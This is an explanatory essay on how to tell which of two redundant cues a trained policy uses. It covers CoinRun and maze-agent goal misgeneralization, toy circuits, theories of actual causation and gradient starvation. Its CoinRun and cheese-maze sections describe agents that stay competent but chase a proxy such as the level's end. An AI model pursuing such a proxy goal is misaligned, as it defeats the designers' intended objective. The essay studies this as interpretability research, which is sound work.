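# Which cue does a trained policy track when two cues are each enough? Redundant encodings and causal overdetermination

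## What does it mean for a policy to track one cue, and when does the usual test fail?

A policy is the function that turns what an agent observes into an action. In today's AI systems it is usually a neural network. Designers define a reward, and a learning algorithm adjusts the network to make rewarded actions more likely. The reward depends only on the actions, so if two features of the environment always appear together during training, the network can earn full reward by following either or both.

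Researchers need to know which feature a policy tracks to predict what the agent will do outside its training environment, when the two features no longer occur together. They usually test this by changing one feature, holding everything else fixed, and checking whether the action changes. The test works when a single feature drives the action. It fails when the network carries two features that are each enough to produce the action, because removing one leaves the other in place. *Representation in large language models* (2025) gives the example of a house that burns down when a grease fire and a lightning strike coincide. The house would still have burned down if only one of them had happened, yet both played a causal part.

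### The coin and the wall

In CoinRun, a simple video game, an agent starts at the left of a level, avoids enemies and obstacles, and earns a reward for reaching a coin. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents on levels where the coin was always at the right-hand end, next to a wall. When they later put the coin elsewhere, the agents generally ignored it and ran to the end of the level. The researchers call this goal misgeneralization, meaning that the agent stays competent but pursues the wrong goal.

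A cue is a feature of the input that could guide the action. The coin is the target, the cue that the designers meant the policy to follow. The wall is a proxy, a cue that went with the target throughout training. Real environments usually offer more than one proxy. "Keep going right" would also have worked in every training level, and the CoinRun agents seemed to follow that rule rather than the wall. When the researchers built an end wall that the agent could walk through, it kept going right all 114 times it got there. The wall is still a simpler example because a designer can put it on either side of the agent.

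Under the usual test, a policy tracks a cue if changing that cue alone changes the action. The test rests on an old idea about causes, set out in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability*, that if C causes E, then manipulating C in the right way is a way of changing E. A barometer's reading helps predict a storm, but moving the dial by hand does not cause one, because air pressure drives both. Manipulating C in the right way means making a surgical change, one that can affect E only through C. If an edit that erases the coin from the screen also smudges the wall, a change in behaviour is poor evidence that the agent tracks the coin.

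An intervention reruns the network with an input or an internal activation set to a chosen value. Activations are the numbers that the network's units compute on the way from input to action. Ablation is an intervention that removes a component's contribution, for instance by setting it to zero or to its average. According to *On the Mechanistic Interpretability of Neural Networks for Causality in Bio-statistics* (2025), ablation tests whether a component is necessary for the behaviour. A component with a working substitute is not necessary, however much it contributes when both are running.

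### Encoded and used

A network can encode a cue without using it. To test whether a network encodes a cue, researchers train a probe, a small classifier that predicts the cue from the network's activations. If the probe succeeds, the network encodes the cue. The network uses the cue only if changing the cue, or its encoding, can change the action. A pathway is a chain of components that carries information from a cue to the action, and a network can encode a cue in units that have no pathway to the action.

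*Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2021) gives a small example of a network that takes three integers i, j and k and outputs their sum. One hidden unit computes i + j, another computes i + j + k, and a third holds k, but the output depends only on the unit with the full sum. A probe can recover i + j perfectly from its unit, yet erasing that unit doesn't change the output.

Trained networks have the same gap. *Probing the Probing Paradigm* (2020) argues that networks can encode properties incidentally, so a successful probe does not show that the model needs the property for its task. *Amnesic Probing* (2020) tests how a model uses information, rather than how easily a probe can extract it, by removing a property from the representation and measuring how the output changes. According to the summary in *Response-Relevant Information Is Not Sufficient for Neural Training-State Equivalence*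 (2026), probe performance did not correlate with a property's importance to the task. Some of what probes find does not come from training. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) reports that probes for the sentiment of film reviews beat guessing on every layer of the language model BERT, but did not significantly beat the same probes on copies of BERT with random weights on any layer.

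Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, place associations and effects on different rungs of a ladder. A probe establishes an association, which is not enough to support a claim about effects. Establishing an effect takes an intervention. The probe has an additional problem if the coin and the wall always lie in the same direction, because the labels for "coin to the right" and "wall to the right" are then identical and a probe for one is also a probe for the other. Joshi and colleagues illustrate the general point with sentiment and topic, where testing whether the two vary independently requires cases in which one changes and the other does not.

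### Five toy policies

Small circuits show exactly where the usual test fails. Let T = 1 if the coin is to the right of the agent and 0 otherwise. Let P = 1 if the end wall is to the right and 0 otherwise. Let R, a number from 0 to 1, be the agent's tendency to go right. Suppose training includes mirror-image levels, with the coin and the wall both on the left, so that the cues vary but T = P throughout. Such training could produce the five policies below, where A and B are units inside the network.

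- Single: R = T.
- Parallel: R = A or B, with A = T and B = P.
- Backup: R = A or B, with A = T and B = (P and not T).
- Sum: R = T/2 + P/2.
- Joint: R = T and P.

| T (coin) | P (wall) | Occurs in training | Single | Parallel | Backup | Sum | Joint |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | yes | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | yes | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | no | 1 | 1 | 1 | ½ | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | no | 0 | 1 | 1 | ½ | 0 |

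The five policies agree on both inputs that occur in training, so they earn the same reward there. Something other than the reward, such as the network's architecture or its random starting weights, must determine which one the network learns.

In the (1,1) row, the coin and the wall are both to the agent's right. In Single, erasing the coin takes R from 1 to 0 and erasing the wall does nothing, so the usual test correctly identifies the coin. In Joint, erasing either cue takes R to 0, and in Sum it halves R, so the test identifies both. In Parallel and Backup, erasing either cue alone leaves R at 1, so the test, read literally, implies that these two policies track neither cue. But erasing both cues together takes R to 0, so they cannot be ignoring both.

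The result depends on where the test starts. If it starts at (0,0) instead and switches cues on one at a time, either cue alone takes R from 0 to 1 in Parallel and Backup, so the test identifies both. Joint does not respond, because neither cue moves it without the other. Removing a cue tests whether it is necessary in that situation, while adding one tests whether it is sufficient. A researcher who only removes cues will therefore misjudge Parallel, and one who only adds them will misjudge Joint.

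*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* proves a version of this for a circuit in which two units each copy a single input and the output is on if either unit is on. (On training inputs, where T = P, Parallel is exactly this circuit.) If an explanation counts as good when the units it names reproduce the behaviour with the rest ablated, then each unit alone and the pair all score perfectly. Choosing the smallest explanation does not resolve the tie between the two units, because they are interchangeable. A better test is to force one unit on while the input is off. The output comes on, and only the explanation that names both units predicts this for each of them. This test requires knowing which units to force, which is the hard part in a large network.

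For Sum, the verdict also depends on what the researcher measures. If the agent goes right with probability R, erasing one cue makes it go right half the time. If it instead goes right whenever R exceeds a fixed threshold, Sum acts exactly like Parallel for any threshold from 0 to just under ½, and like Joint for any threshold from ½ to just under 1. With a threshold, the graded difference shows up in R but not in the action.

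No experiment on the cues can separate Parallel from Backup, because "T or (P and not T)" is logically the same as "T or P". They differ only in their internal pathways. With both cues to the right, Parallel has A = 1 and B = 1, so both pathways are active and each would be enough on its own, which philosophers call overdetermination. Backup has A = 1 and B = 0, because the coin's presence keeps the wall pathway switched off and the coin pathway alone produces the action. Philosophers call this preemption.

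Intervening on the units can distinguish Parallel from Backup. If we hold A at 0 while the coin stays on the screen, Parallel still goes right, through B, but Backup stops because its B reads the coin directly and stays off. So ablating the coin pathway changes what Backup does, although removing the coin does not. This result depends on the wiring, because if the gate on B read A instead of the coin (B = P and not A), holding A at 0 would switch B on, and Backup would go right just as Parallel does.

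### Three kinds of redundancy

People use "redundancy" to describe three situations that are easy to confuse. Each is a fact about something different and needs different experiments.

Training data may not distinguish between two cues. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) calls a level "distinguishing" if the intended goal and the proxy differ in it, and "non-distinguishing" if they do not. Every level with T = P is non-distinguishing. But this label describes the levels and leaves open what happens inside the network. All five toy policies fit such data, including Single, which has no redundancy. In *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023) trained 100 agents to reach a yellow line in a small maze, varying only the random seed. When they then offered a green line and a yellow gem, many agents went for the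 line and others for the gem. They favour the explanation that yellow appears in both the red and the green channel of the image, and that different agents had learned to find the line through different channels. If so, the cues that mattered were not quite the "colour" and "shape" that a human observer would have listed.

Even when it is clear which cue a network tracks, the network may encode that cue in several places. In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) studied an agent whose training mazes always had a piece of cheese near the top-right corner. Of the 128 channels (grids of activations) at one point in the network, 11 tracked the cheese. Replacing those 11 with values from a maze with the cheese elsewhere changed the agent's most likely move in 40% of 200 mazes, compared with 11% when the values came from a maze with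 the cheese in the same place. Moving the actual cheese steered the agent more strongly than editing all 11 channels, so those channels did not account for all of the cheese's influence.

*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (Arghal, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports a starker case in a language model that navigates a grid written as text. Probes could recover roughly where the agent and the goal were. The researchers then copied in activations from a run where the agent or the goal stood somewhere else. Copying into any one of three layers never changed the model's move, in 456 runs, while copying into all layers at once always did. Someone who tested only single layers might have concluded that the model did not use these positions. The ordinary test on the input shows that it did, because moving the agent or the goal on the grid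 changed the move in the examples they used.

Parallel and Backup differ in having a separate pathway for each of the two cues. *Mixing Mechanisms* (Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger, 2025) analyses a real example in language models in detail. Given "Pete loves jam, Ann loves pie" and the question of who loves pie, a model could find Ann by the position of the clause, by the word "pie" that the clause shares with the question, or by a direct pointer to "Ann" set up earlier in the computation. All three lead to Ann on ordinary text, so it cannot separate them. The researchers built pairs of texts with the names and foods rearranged so that, when they copied activations from one run into the other, position, shared word and pointer each pointed to a different answer.

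All three signals influenced the answer across nine models, in proportions that varied with the place in the list. With 20 clauses, position controlled the answer at the beginning and end of the list but accounted for only about 20% of the behaviour in the middle, where the other two signals took over. The signals also added to and suppressed one another, so these models are closer to Sum than to the either-or of Parallel.

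### When the cues point in different directions

The table of toy policies doesn't distinguish a coin on the left from no coin at all, since T = 0 in both cases, and R measures only the pull to the right. An agent that can also go left needs a second output, L, with a mirror-image circuit behind it. If the coin is on the left and the wall is on the right, Single goes left, to the coin. Parallel has R = 1 because of the wall and L = 1 because of the coin, and "A or B" contains no rule for choosing between them. Backup's behavior depends on what "not T" means. If it means "no coin to the right", the wall pathway switches on and R ties with L. If it means "no coin anywhere", the wall pathway stays off and the agent goes left.

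So two networks with identical tables can run in opposite directions when the cues conflict, because they break the tie differently and neither the training levels nor the removal tests exercise the tie-break. It is also risky to infer from a conflict test that the agent has not learned a cue. An agent that runs to the wall when the coin is elsewhere may still have a working coin pathway that the wall pathway overrides. There is a hint of this in the CoinRun results. Langosco and colleagues estimated how often an agent that could not see the coin would miss it on the way to the end, and their agents missed it less often than that, even when training had always put the coin next to the end wall.

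A single policy can also resolve the conflict differently from one case to the next. Mini and colleagues ran their agent in about 5,000 mazes where it had to choose between the cheese and the top-right corner, and it sometimes went to the cheese and sometimes to the corner. Predictions based on three distances, such as the one from the point of choice to the cheese, were right in 82.4% of mazes, compared with 71.4% for always guessing the cheese. The choices can be quite orderly even though training did not require them. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, trained maze agents to reach objects of a given colour and shape, then offered them pairs of objects with new combinations of the two. Shape usually influenced the choice more than colour, and a single score per object correctly predicted which object an agent would choose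 more often in about 90% of held-out pairs.

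## When two causes would each have been enough, which one is the cause?

When the coin and the end wall are both to the agent's right, the removal test identifies neither cue as the cause in Parallel or Backup. Lawyers and philosophers have long studied this problem in cases about fires, gunshots and broken windows. They ask about actual causes, meaning the causes of one particular event. For example, "his smoking caused his cancer" names an actual cause, while "smoking causes cancer" describes a tendency. The claim that a policy tracks the coin is closer to a claim about a tendency, but the evidence for it comes from particular levels. The hard levels are those where both cues are present and either one alone would have been enough.

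### Lewis and the two rocks

Lawyers use a "but-for" test, under which C caused E if E would not have happened but for C. The removal test applies the same reasoning, and both fail when another cause would have been enough. *Pearl on Actual Causation* (Hitchcock, 2021) gives an example with two children, Suzy and Billy, who throw rocks at a window and never miss. Billy lets Suzy go first and will throw only if she doesn't. Suzy's rock breaks the window. If she hadn't thrown, Billy's rock would have broken it, so her throw fails the but-for test, yet it is natural to say that she broke the window.

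In 1973 the philosopher David Lewis proposed a theory of causation that gets this case right. Lewis treated dependence as enough for causation but not necessary for it. C also causes E if a chain of events runs from C to E and each event in the chain depends on the one before. Suzy's rock would not have flown if she had not thrown it. The window would not have broken if the rock had vanished in mid-air, because Suzy would still have thrown and so Billy would not have. This second step assumes that removing the rock in flight changes later events but not earlier ones. Interventions on a network follow the same rule, since overwriting a unit's activation changes the units downstream of it but not the input.

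Backup has the same causal structure as this story. The coin unit A depends on the coin T, and the action R depends on A, since holding A at 0 stops the agent. The coin is therefore a cause, through the chain from T to A to R. No chain starts from the wall, because when the coin is there, B stays at 0 with or without the wall.

The chain breaks in the variant of Backup whose gate reads A instead of the coin, because holding A at 0 switches B on, so R does not depend on A. In the matching story, Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a window. Suzy's rock arrives slightly ahead and smashes the glass, and Billy's passes through the empty frame. If Suzy's rock had vanished just before impact, Billy's would have broken the window. Philosophers call this late preemption because the backup process is still under way when the effect occurs. In early preemption, the main process has already cut the backup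 off by then, as when Billy never throws his rock. Lewis's 1973 theory handles early preemption but fails on late preemption, although Suzy plainly broke the window in both stories.

Lewis's theory also fails when the two rocks land together. *Actual Causation* (Andreas and Günther, 2022) gives the case of two soldiers who shoot a prisoner at the same moment, each with a fatal bullet. On Lewis's theory neither shot is a cause, which leaves open what killed the prisoner. Parallel is the network version of this case, since R does not depend on A while B is on, or on B while A is on.

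Trumping preemption is stranger because nothing interrupts the backup cause. A major and a sergeant both shout "Charge!" and a corporal charges. The corporal obeys the major whenever the major gives an order, and the sergeant only when the major is silent. According to *Causal Sufficiency and Actual Causation* (Beckers, 2021), most people judge that the sergeant's order did not cause the charge. A policy has this structure if it heads for the coin whenever it sees one and for the wall otherwise. Erasing the coin is like silencing the major, and the agent still goes right because of the wall. Moving the coin to the left is like having the major give a contrary order, and the agent turns round. So a researcher who only deletes cues can miss a dependence that moving them would reveal.

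### Is each rock a cause, or only the pair?

A good theory of causation should distinguish the rock that hits the window first from the one that arrives late. When both hit at once, there is no such difference, and philosophers disagree about what caused the window to break. *Overdetermining Causes* (Schaffer, 2003) names the two sides. Individualists hold that each throw caused the break, while collectivists hold that only the two throws together did. Simple theories of causation imply one view or the other. If an effect must depend on its causes, collectivism follows, because the window would have survived only if neither child had thrown. If a cause is anything that guarantees the effect given the laws of nature, individualism follows, because each throw guarantees a broken window.

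Some philosophers have tried to avoid the question. Bunzl argued in 1979 that real overdetermination never happens, because with only one rock the window would have shattered slightly differently, and that would have been a different event. Schaffer replies that by this standard a hound baying in the distance helps cause a murder, since its sound presumably makes some tiny difference to exactly how and when the murder happens. Researchers could make the same move with policies by looking at the exact probability that the agent goes right instead of whether it does. In a large network, removing the coin would probably shift that probability a little even if the wall pathway were enough on its own, but so would many background changes that nobody would call a cue.

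Kim worried instead that two rocks hitting a window at the same instant is too great a coincidence to build a theory on. Schaffer answers with the example of one big rock, whose eastern and western halves would each have been enough to break the window. The halves arrive together because physical forces hold them together. The redundancy in a trained policy is no coincidence either, because the designers put T and P together in every training level.

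Schaffer sides with the individualists and gives four arguments, some of which apply to policies better than others. One is that each throw has the features we expect of a cause. Someone who knows only about Suzy's throw can predict that the window will break and explain why it did. Suzy could change how it breaks by throwing harder, and she deserves blame for breaking it. In Parallel, we can likewise predict that the agent goes right from knowing that the coin is to the right. But in Backup we can make the same prediction from the wall, even though the wall pathway is off, so we cannot use successful prediction to distinguish a working cause from an idle one. The point about manipulation fails for Parallel, because no change to the coin alone moves R while the wall is there. It holds for Sum, whose output is graded, but blame has no counterpart in any of these policies.

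Mellor, a collectivist, objected that a cause must raise the probability of its effect. If two throws are each enough to break a window, neither can do this, because the other already makes the probability 1. Schaffer replied that some undoubted causes also fail to raise the probability of their effects. Suppose a vandal with a weak arm throws first, and this stops a second vandal with a strong arm from throwing. The first throw may lower the probability that the window breaks and still break it.

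Schaffer's second argument is that an unbroken process connects each throw to the window. A collectivist can answer that dependence is also a good sign of causation, and the window's breaking doesn't depend on either throw alone. But we have already seen from preemption that an effect can fail to depend on its cause, while the known exceptions to the process criterion don't apply to the two rocks. This argument transfers best to networks, because researchers can check whether a pathway carries its signal all the way. Both pathways do so in Parallel, whereas in Backup the wall's signal stops at B.

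The third argument is a dilemma. If neither throw does anything individually, it is a mystery how the two together can break a window. If each contributes some of the force, then each contributes enough to have broken the window alone. Parallel fits the second description, since A at 1 is enough to switch R on. The last argument is about wording. People lean towards individualism when they hear about nine riflemen and towards collectivism when they hear about one firing squad, and Schaffer thinks only the individualist can explain away the reaction that goes against their own view. This evidence is about how people talk, so it has little bearing on a network.

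Both sides agree about how Parallel responds to every experiment but disagree about how to describe it. Neither description is good enough for predicting behavior, because a useful account has to distinguish Parallel from Joint, which stops if either cue disappears. "Each cue is a cause" is also true of Joint, and "the pair is the cause" sounds even more like Joint.

### Necessary elements of sufficient sets

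Under one well-known test, an event is a cause if it is a necessary element of a sufficient set. This means that some set of actual conditions that includes the event guaranteed the effect, and the same set without the event would not. Wright coined the acronym NESS for this in 1988, and Mackie had formulated a similar idea in 1965. In Parallel, the set containing only T = 1 guarantees that the agent goes right, and the empty set does not, so the coin passes. The wall passes in the same way. In Joint, the smallest sufficient set contains both cues, so both pass here too.

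The test fails on Backup, which responds to the cues exactly as Parallel does. The wall's presence guarantees that the agent goes right, so the wall passes the test even though its pathway is off and it is only a preempted backup. Beckers found the same fault in a version that requires only that setting one variable always brings about the effect. That version counts Billy's throw as a cause even when Suzy's rock arrives first.

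Beckers's preferred repair is to require sufficiency at every link along the path from cause to effect. One setting is directly sufficient for another if it guarantees the other whatever values the remaining variables take. In Parallel, P = 1 guarantees B = 1, and B = 1 guarantees R = 1, so the wall is sufficient at every link to the action. In Backup, P = 1 doesn't guarantee any value of B, because B also depends on the coin. Adding the actual fact T = 1 to P = 1 doesn't make the wall qualify, because the set then guarantees R = 1 through A and would do so without the wall. The coin is sufficient at every link through A with no added facts. Beckers also requires that the set stop being sufficient along that path, or any part of it, when the candidate cause takes some other value, and the coin meets this condition too.

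### Freezing what actually happened

The most influential definitions of actual causation come from Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl, who published one in 2001 and revised it in 2005. *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality* (Halpern, 2015) made it much simpler. The definition applies to a causal model, which is a list of variables and, for each, an equation that fixes its value from the others, with no loops. A feed-forward network is already a causal model, with its units as the variables and its arithmetic as the equations. Let X stand for one or more variables with actual values x, and let φ be the effect. Then X = x is an actual cause of φ if three conditions hold.

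- AC1: X = x and φ both actually occur.
- AC2: there is a set W of other variables, with actual values w, and an alternative setting x′ of X, such that setting X to x′ while holding W at w makes φ false. In symbols, [X ← x′, W ← w] ¬φ.
- AC3: X is minimal, so no smaller subset of X satisfies AC1 and AC2.

When W is empty, AC2 is the but-for test. When W has members, AC2 changes the candidate cause while holding some of the other facts as they were. Suzy's throw passes because Billy's rock did not in fact hit the window, and if that fact is held fixed, the window would not break without her throw. AC3 excludes unnecessary conditions from a cause. Without it, if dropping a lit cigarette caused a fire, then dropping the cigarette and sneezing would also be a cause. When X contains several variables, Halpern calls each of them part of a cause.

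When both cues are to the right, T = P = 1 and the toy policies produce the effect R = 1.

In Single, setting T to 0 makes R = 0 without freezing any other variable, so T is a cause. Changing P never changes R, so P is not a cause.

In Parallel, every variable is at 1. Setting T to 0 switches A off, but B and R stay on. Freezing other variables doesn't change this, because they can only be frozen at their actual value, 1. T therefore fails AC2, and so does P. Setting both to 0 makes R = 0, so the pair satisfies AC2, and since neither does so alone, it also satisfies AC3. The pair is the cause, and each cue is part of that cause.

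In Backup, A = 1 and B = 0. If we freeze B at 0 and set T to 0, then A and R are both 0, so the coin is a cause by itself. The wall is not a cause, because setting P to 0 leaves A at 1 no matter which other variables are frozen. It is not part of a cause either. Any set of changes that stops the agent has to include T or A, and each of those is already a cause alone, so adding the wall would violate AC3. The same reasoning works when the gate on B reads A, the case where Lewis's chain failed.

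In Joint, setting either cue to 0 stops the agent, so each cue is a full cause. The 2015 definition therefore distinguishes Parallel from Joint, which Halpern considers an advantage.

To carry out these steps as an experiment, we run the network with both cues present and record B, then erase the coin and run the network again with B held at the recorded value. Parallel goes right and Backup stops, whichever signal the gate reads, whereas holding A at 0 works for only one of the two wirings. The experiment requires knowing where B is in the network.

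Urbaniak, Witty and colleagues (2026), in *A Computationally Feasible Framework for Causal Probabilistic Explanation*, give an everyday case with the same causal structure as Backup. A bank rejects every woman who applies for a loan and checks the credit scores of men only. Alice, who has bad credit, applies and the bank rejects her. It would still have rejected her if she had been a man, because she would have failed the credit check, or if her credit had been good, because she was a woman. Yet it clearly rejected her for her gender, since it never looked at her score. Her gender makes a difference if we hold fixed that she did not fail a credit check, because a man who did not fail one would have received the loan.

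If we leave A and B out of the model and keep only T, P and R, then Parallel and Backup both become R = T or P. No unit is at 0 to freeze, so Backup gets the same verdict as Parallel, that the pair of cues is the cause and each cue is part of it. To find the preemption in Backup, Halpern's test needs B but not A, while Lewis's chain needs A but not B. The verdict therefore depends partly on which units the analyst includes in the model.

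Extra units can also turn part of a cause into a full cause. Halpern shows this with a forest fire that a dropped match or a lightning strike could each have started. For a policy, suppose the network has one unit that fires for the coin alone, one for the wall alone and one for both together, and the agent goes right if any of them fires. It behaves identically to Parallel on every input. When both cues are present, the "coin alone" and "wall alone" units are at 0. If we hold them at 0 and erase the coin, the agent stops, so the coin is now a full cause, and so is the wall. Halpern defends this result by arguing that without the lightning the fire would still have happened, but by a different mechanism.

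### Where the definitions disagree

The table gives the verdicts with both cues to the right. "T, P" means that each cue is a cause by itself.

| Policy | But-for test | Lewis's chain | 2001 and 2005 definitions | 2015 definition | Beckers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single | T | T | T | T | T |
| Parallel | neither | neither | T, P | the pair | T, P |
| Backup, gate reads T | neither | T | T | T | T |
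| Backup, gate reads A | neither | neither | T | T | T |
| Joint | T, P | T, P | T, P | T, P | T, P |

The three newer columns differ only on Parallel, because the definitions differ in what they allow the analyst to imagine. The 2001 and 2005 definitions let the variables in W take values they did not actually have. To test the coin in Parallel, we can therefore imagine the wall gone, and then the action depends on the coin. This freedom alone would also make Billy a cause when Suzy's rock arrives first. The definitions prevent this with a second condition, that the effect must still occur when the candidate cause keeps its actual value, W has its imagined values, and any of the remaining variables return to their actual values. In Backup, imagining the coin gone lets the wall switch B on, but returning B to its actual value of 0 stops the agent, so the wall does not meet this condition.

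The 2001 definition still counts too many things as causes. Halpern retells the example that prompted its revision, in which a prisoner dies if A loads a gun and B fires it, or if C loads and fires another. A loads, B does not fire, and C shoots the prisoner. The 2001 definition makes A's loading a cause of the death, because it lets us consider the case where B fires and C does not. The counterpart in a network is a wall signal that a closed gate stops from affecting the action, while the coin alone determines it. A definition for deciding which cue a policy uses should not count the wall as a cause there. The 2005 and 2015 definitions don't, and neither does Beckers's.

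The 2015 definition is arguably too strict about copied signals. Suppose a unit B copies the coin unit A, and the agent goes right if either is on. Setting A to 0 switches both off, so A passes the but-for test. Setting B to 0 changes nothing, and AC3 excludes any set that contains both. So B is not even part of a cause, although it is on and would be enough by itself to make the agent go right. Beckers discusses a case that Rosenberg and Glymour raised against the definition, in which a gang leader orders an obedient gang to join in a murder and all of them shoot at once. Under the 2015 definition, only the leader is a cause of the death. The 2001 and 2005 definitions and Beckers's own all count the followers as causes too. For a network that carries the same signal in several places, the choice of definition therefore determines whether the copies get any credit or only the original does.

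The weight of each cue also matters. Halpern imagines two companies that dump 100 and 60 kilograms of pollutant into a river and kill the fish. If it takes 120 kilograms to kill them, each company is a cause. Under the 2015 definition, the two together are the cause if it takes 50, and only the larger polluter is a cause if it takes 80. Under the older definitions, the smaller company is also a cause in the 80-kilogram case if the larger one could have dumped, for example, 50 kilograms. The same applies to a policy that adds a strong coin signal to a weak wall signal and goes right when the sum exceeds a threshold. If the coin signal alone exceeds the threshold and the wall signal alone does not, only the coin is a cause under the 2015 definition, even if the wall signal also pushes the policy right at every step.

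People can judge two cases differently even when the same equations describe both. In another of Halpern's cases, an assassin decides not to poison a victim's coffee, and a bodyguard, unaware of this, adds an antidote. The victim survives if there is no poison or if there is an antidote, and both conditions hold, so the structure is the same as in Parallel. Yet most people deny that the antidote caused the survival, while many would count each of two simultaneous rocks as a cause. Halpern treats the antidote as part of a cause, and suggests that also ranking situations by how normal they are can exclude it. A network's weights contain no such ranking, so a researcher who wanted one would have to supply it.

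Freezing has its own false positives. Andreas and Günther raise the case of a railway switch that sends a train down the right-hand track instead of the left. The tracks rejoin further on, so the train arrives either way. If we freeze the fact that the train was not on the left track and then undo the switch, the train never arrives, so flipping the switch counts as a cause of its arrival. Backup becomes the same kind of case if the wall is always to the right, as in the original CoinRun levels. B is then simply "not T", so the agent goes right with or without the coin, and the coin only selects the pathway. Freezing B still makes the coin the cause of going right. That is a fair account of which pathway was active, but it does not mean that this agent needs the coin in those levels.

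Andreas and Günther propose a test that discards information about what happened instead of removing the candidate cause. We discard enough to leave the effect open, then add the candidate cause and see whether the effect follows. The result must hold up when any of the actual facts are put back. In Parallel, discarding everything and then adding the coin guarantees that the agent goes right, so the coin is a cause, and so is the wall. In Backup, adding the wall no longer guarantees the effect once we restore the fact that B was off, so the wall is not a cause. The test is close to the experiment of adding one cue at a time to an empty level, with a check on whether the cue's pathway was in use. It also gives the intuitive answer that the railway switch does not cause the train's arrival, since discarding information never leaves it open whether the train arrives.

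Hitchcock concludes that neither Pearl's definitions nor any that followed match all our judgments, and that actual causation may be partly subjective, like justice. Hitchcock adds that this does not threaten causal structure itself. A model's equations determine what every intervention would do, however we define "cause". Nobody disputes what the toy policies Parallel and Backup do under any setting of their cues and units, and the disagreement in the table is only about the label "cause".

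### Computing actual causes for a network

The 2015 definition is easy to apply by hand to five variables, but larger models require a search. Each variable can be part of the candidate cause, frozen at its actual value, or free to follow its equation, so n on-off variables give roughly 3ⁿ combinations. Halpern proves that deciding whether one variable's value is a cause is NP-complete, so a proposed W can be checked quickly, but no known method finds one quickly in every model. The same question is harder still under the 2001 definition.

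Strobel, Azeem and Leue (2026), in *Computing Actual Causes for Neural Network Predictions under Structured Causal Inputs*, built an algorithm that finds every minimal actual cause of a network's prediction. It takes on-off input features and a causal model of how those features affect one another. It computes bounds on the network's output for whole groups of combinations instead of testing them one at a time. If the bounds show that the prediction can't change anywhere in a group, the algorithm discards the group. If they show that the prediction always changes, the algorithm has found a cause. Otherwise it splits the group and tries again.

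Each run had a time limit of 180 seconds. All runs finished with up to 28 features, where the search space has about 2.3 × 10¹³ combinations and the median time was 34.5 seconds. A third of the runs timed out at 30 features, and all did from 34. Plain enumeration stopped finishing at 22 features. Network size mattered much less than the number of features. With ten features, going from 96 to 8,160 hidden units had little effect on the time. Limiting causes to eight features let almost all runs finish with up to 38 features, but a search without the limit showed that it would miss about 40% of the causes.

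Redundancy was common in these tests. Of the 115 runs that finished, 68.7% had more than one minimal cause, 13.0% had exactly one, and in the remaining 18.3% no permitted change altered the prediction enough to count. Strobel and colleagues also tested a network that flags households in SNAP, the US food-assistance program, for a review of benefit errors. When they ignored how the input features depend on one another, the median number of causes per household rose from 23 to 50, and 14.9% of the reported causes were spurious under their causal model.

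For the coin and the wall, the algorithm's important limit is that it treats only input features as variables. It draws both its causes and its frozen facts from those features, and uses the network only as a function from features to a prediction. Given T and P, it would return the pair for both Parallel and Backup, because the two policies compute the same function. The fact that separates them, B = 0, is inside the network.

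A general algorithm for causal models could in principle take A and B as variables. In *Tracing Actual Causes with Counterfactual Witness Maps*, Woydt, Kersting and colleagues (2026) start from the opposite of the effect, such as an unbroken window, and work backwards through the equations to find every combination of values that could have produced it. They can then test a candidate cause with a single lookup instead of trying each alternative value. They prove that the method finds all the actual causes and nothing else, and in the rock-throwing example it returns Suzy's throw and Suzy's hit. The method is practical for models of up to about 15 variables, but the maze-solving agent that Mini and colleagues studied has 128 channels at one point in the network. Even if each channel were a simple on-off variable, there could be 3¹²⁸, or about 10⁶¹, combinations to consider.

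Halpern's definition requires that freezing some set of facts reveal a dependence. Urbaniak and colleagues sample sets of facts to freeze, rather than searching them all, and average the results into a graded score. They prove that, under certain conditions, the score is positive exactly when the candidate is an actual cause in Halpern's sense. On a synthetic model that included overdetermination and preemption, the scores agreed with the exact verdicts in all ten of their checks, and the method still ran at sizes where exact enumeration was infeasible. Sampling can miss a dependence that only a rare set of frozen facts would reveal, and in the worst case finding it takes as much computation as enumeration. The method also needs a causal model that can simulate what would have happened otherwise.

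Researchers who already suspect a particular pathway can test it without the exact algorithms. They can record the value of B in an ordinary run, then do a second run with the coin erased and B held at that value to see whether the coin satisfies AC2. The exact algorithms can also guarantee that no other cause exists, but so far only for a few dozen variables.

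## When does training leave a network using both cues?

All five toy policies earn the same reward in training, so which wiring a network ends up with depends on how it learns. Gradient descent repeatedly adjusts the weights in small steps that reduce the error. A network may learn one cue so quickly that almost no error remains from which to learn the other, and end up close to Single. It may also learn both cues, usually to different degrees.

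Most of the evidence comes from image classifiers, which are trained on correct labels instead of rewards, and researchers can control how often the cues agree. A few training examples in which the cues disagree are often enough for a classifier to learn both, and some classifiers learn both without any such examples. The evidence from agents is more limited because most experiments record only where the agent goes.

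### How one cue starves another

Suppose the correct answer is "right" and a network gives it a score f, where a higher score means more confidence. Under the usual classification loss, log(1 + e^−f), the update to every weight is multiplied by 1/(1 + e^f), whichever cue the weight depends on. This factor is 0.5 when f = 0 and about 0.007 when f = 5. So if the wall pathway has already raised f to 5, the coin pathway learns about 75 times more slowly than it would at f = 0, other things being equal.

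*On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) introduced the name "gradient starvation" for this effect. It showed that when every example in a class contains one feature and only some contain a second, the common feature slows the learning of the rarer one. In a related experiment, a network trained on brightened dog pictures and darkened cat pictures classified the animals by brightness alone.

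Whether a network uses both cues can depend on frequency and also on how far one cue alone can reduce the error. *Gradient Starvation* (2020) gives an example with points on a plane, where both coordinates help separate two classes. When the classes overlap slightly along the horizontal axis, the network's boundary uses both coordinates. After a small shift that lets a straight line separate the classes, the network gets its error close to zero using the horizontal coordinate alone. The vertical coordinate is as informative as before, but the network has little error left to learn from.

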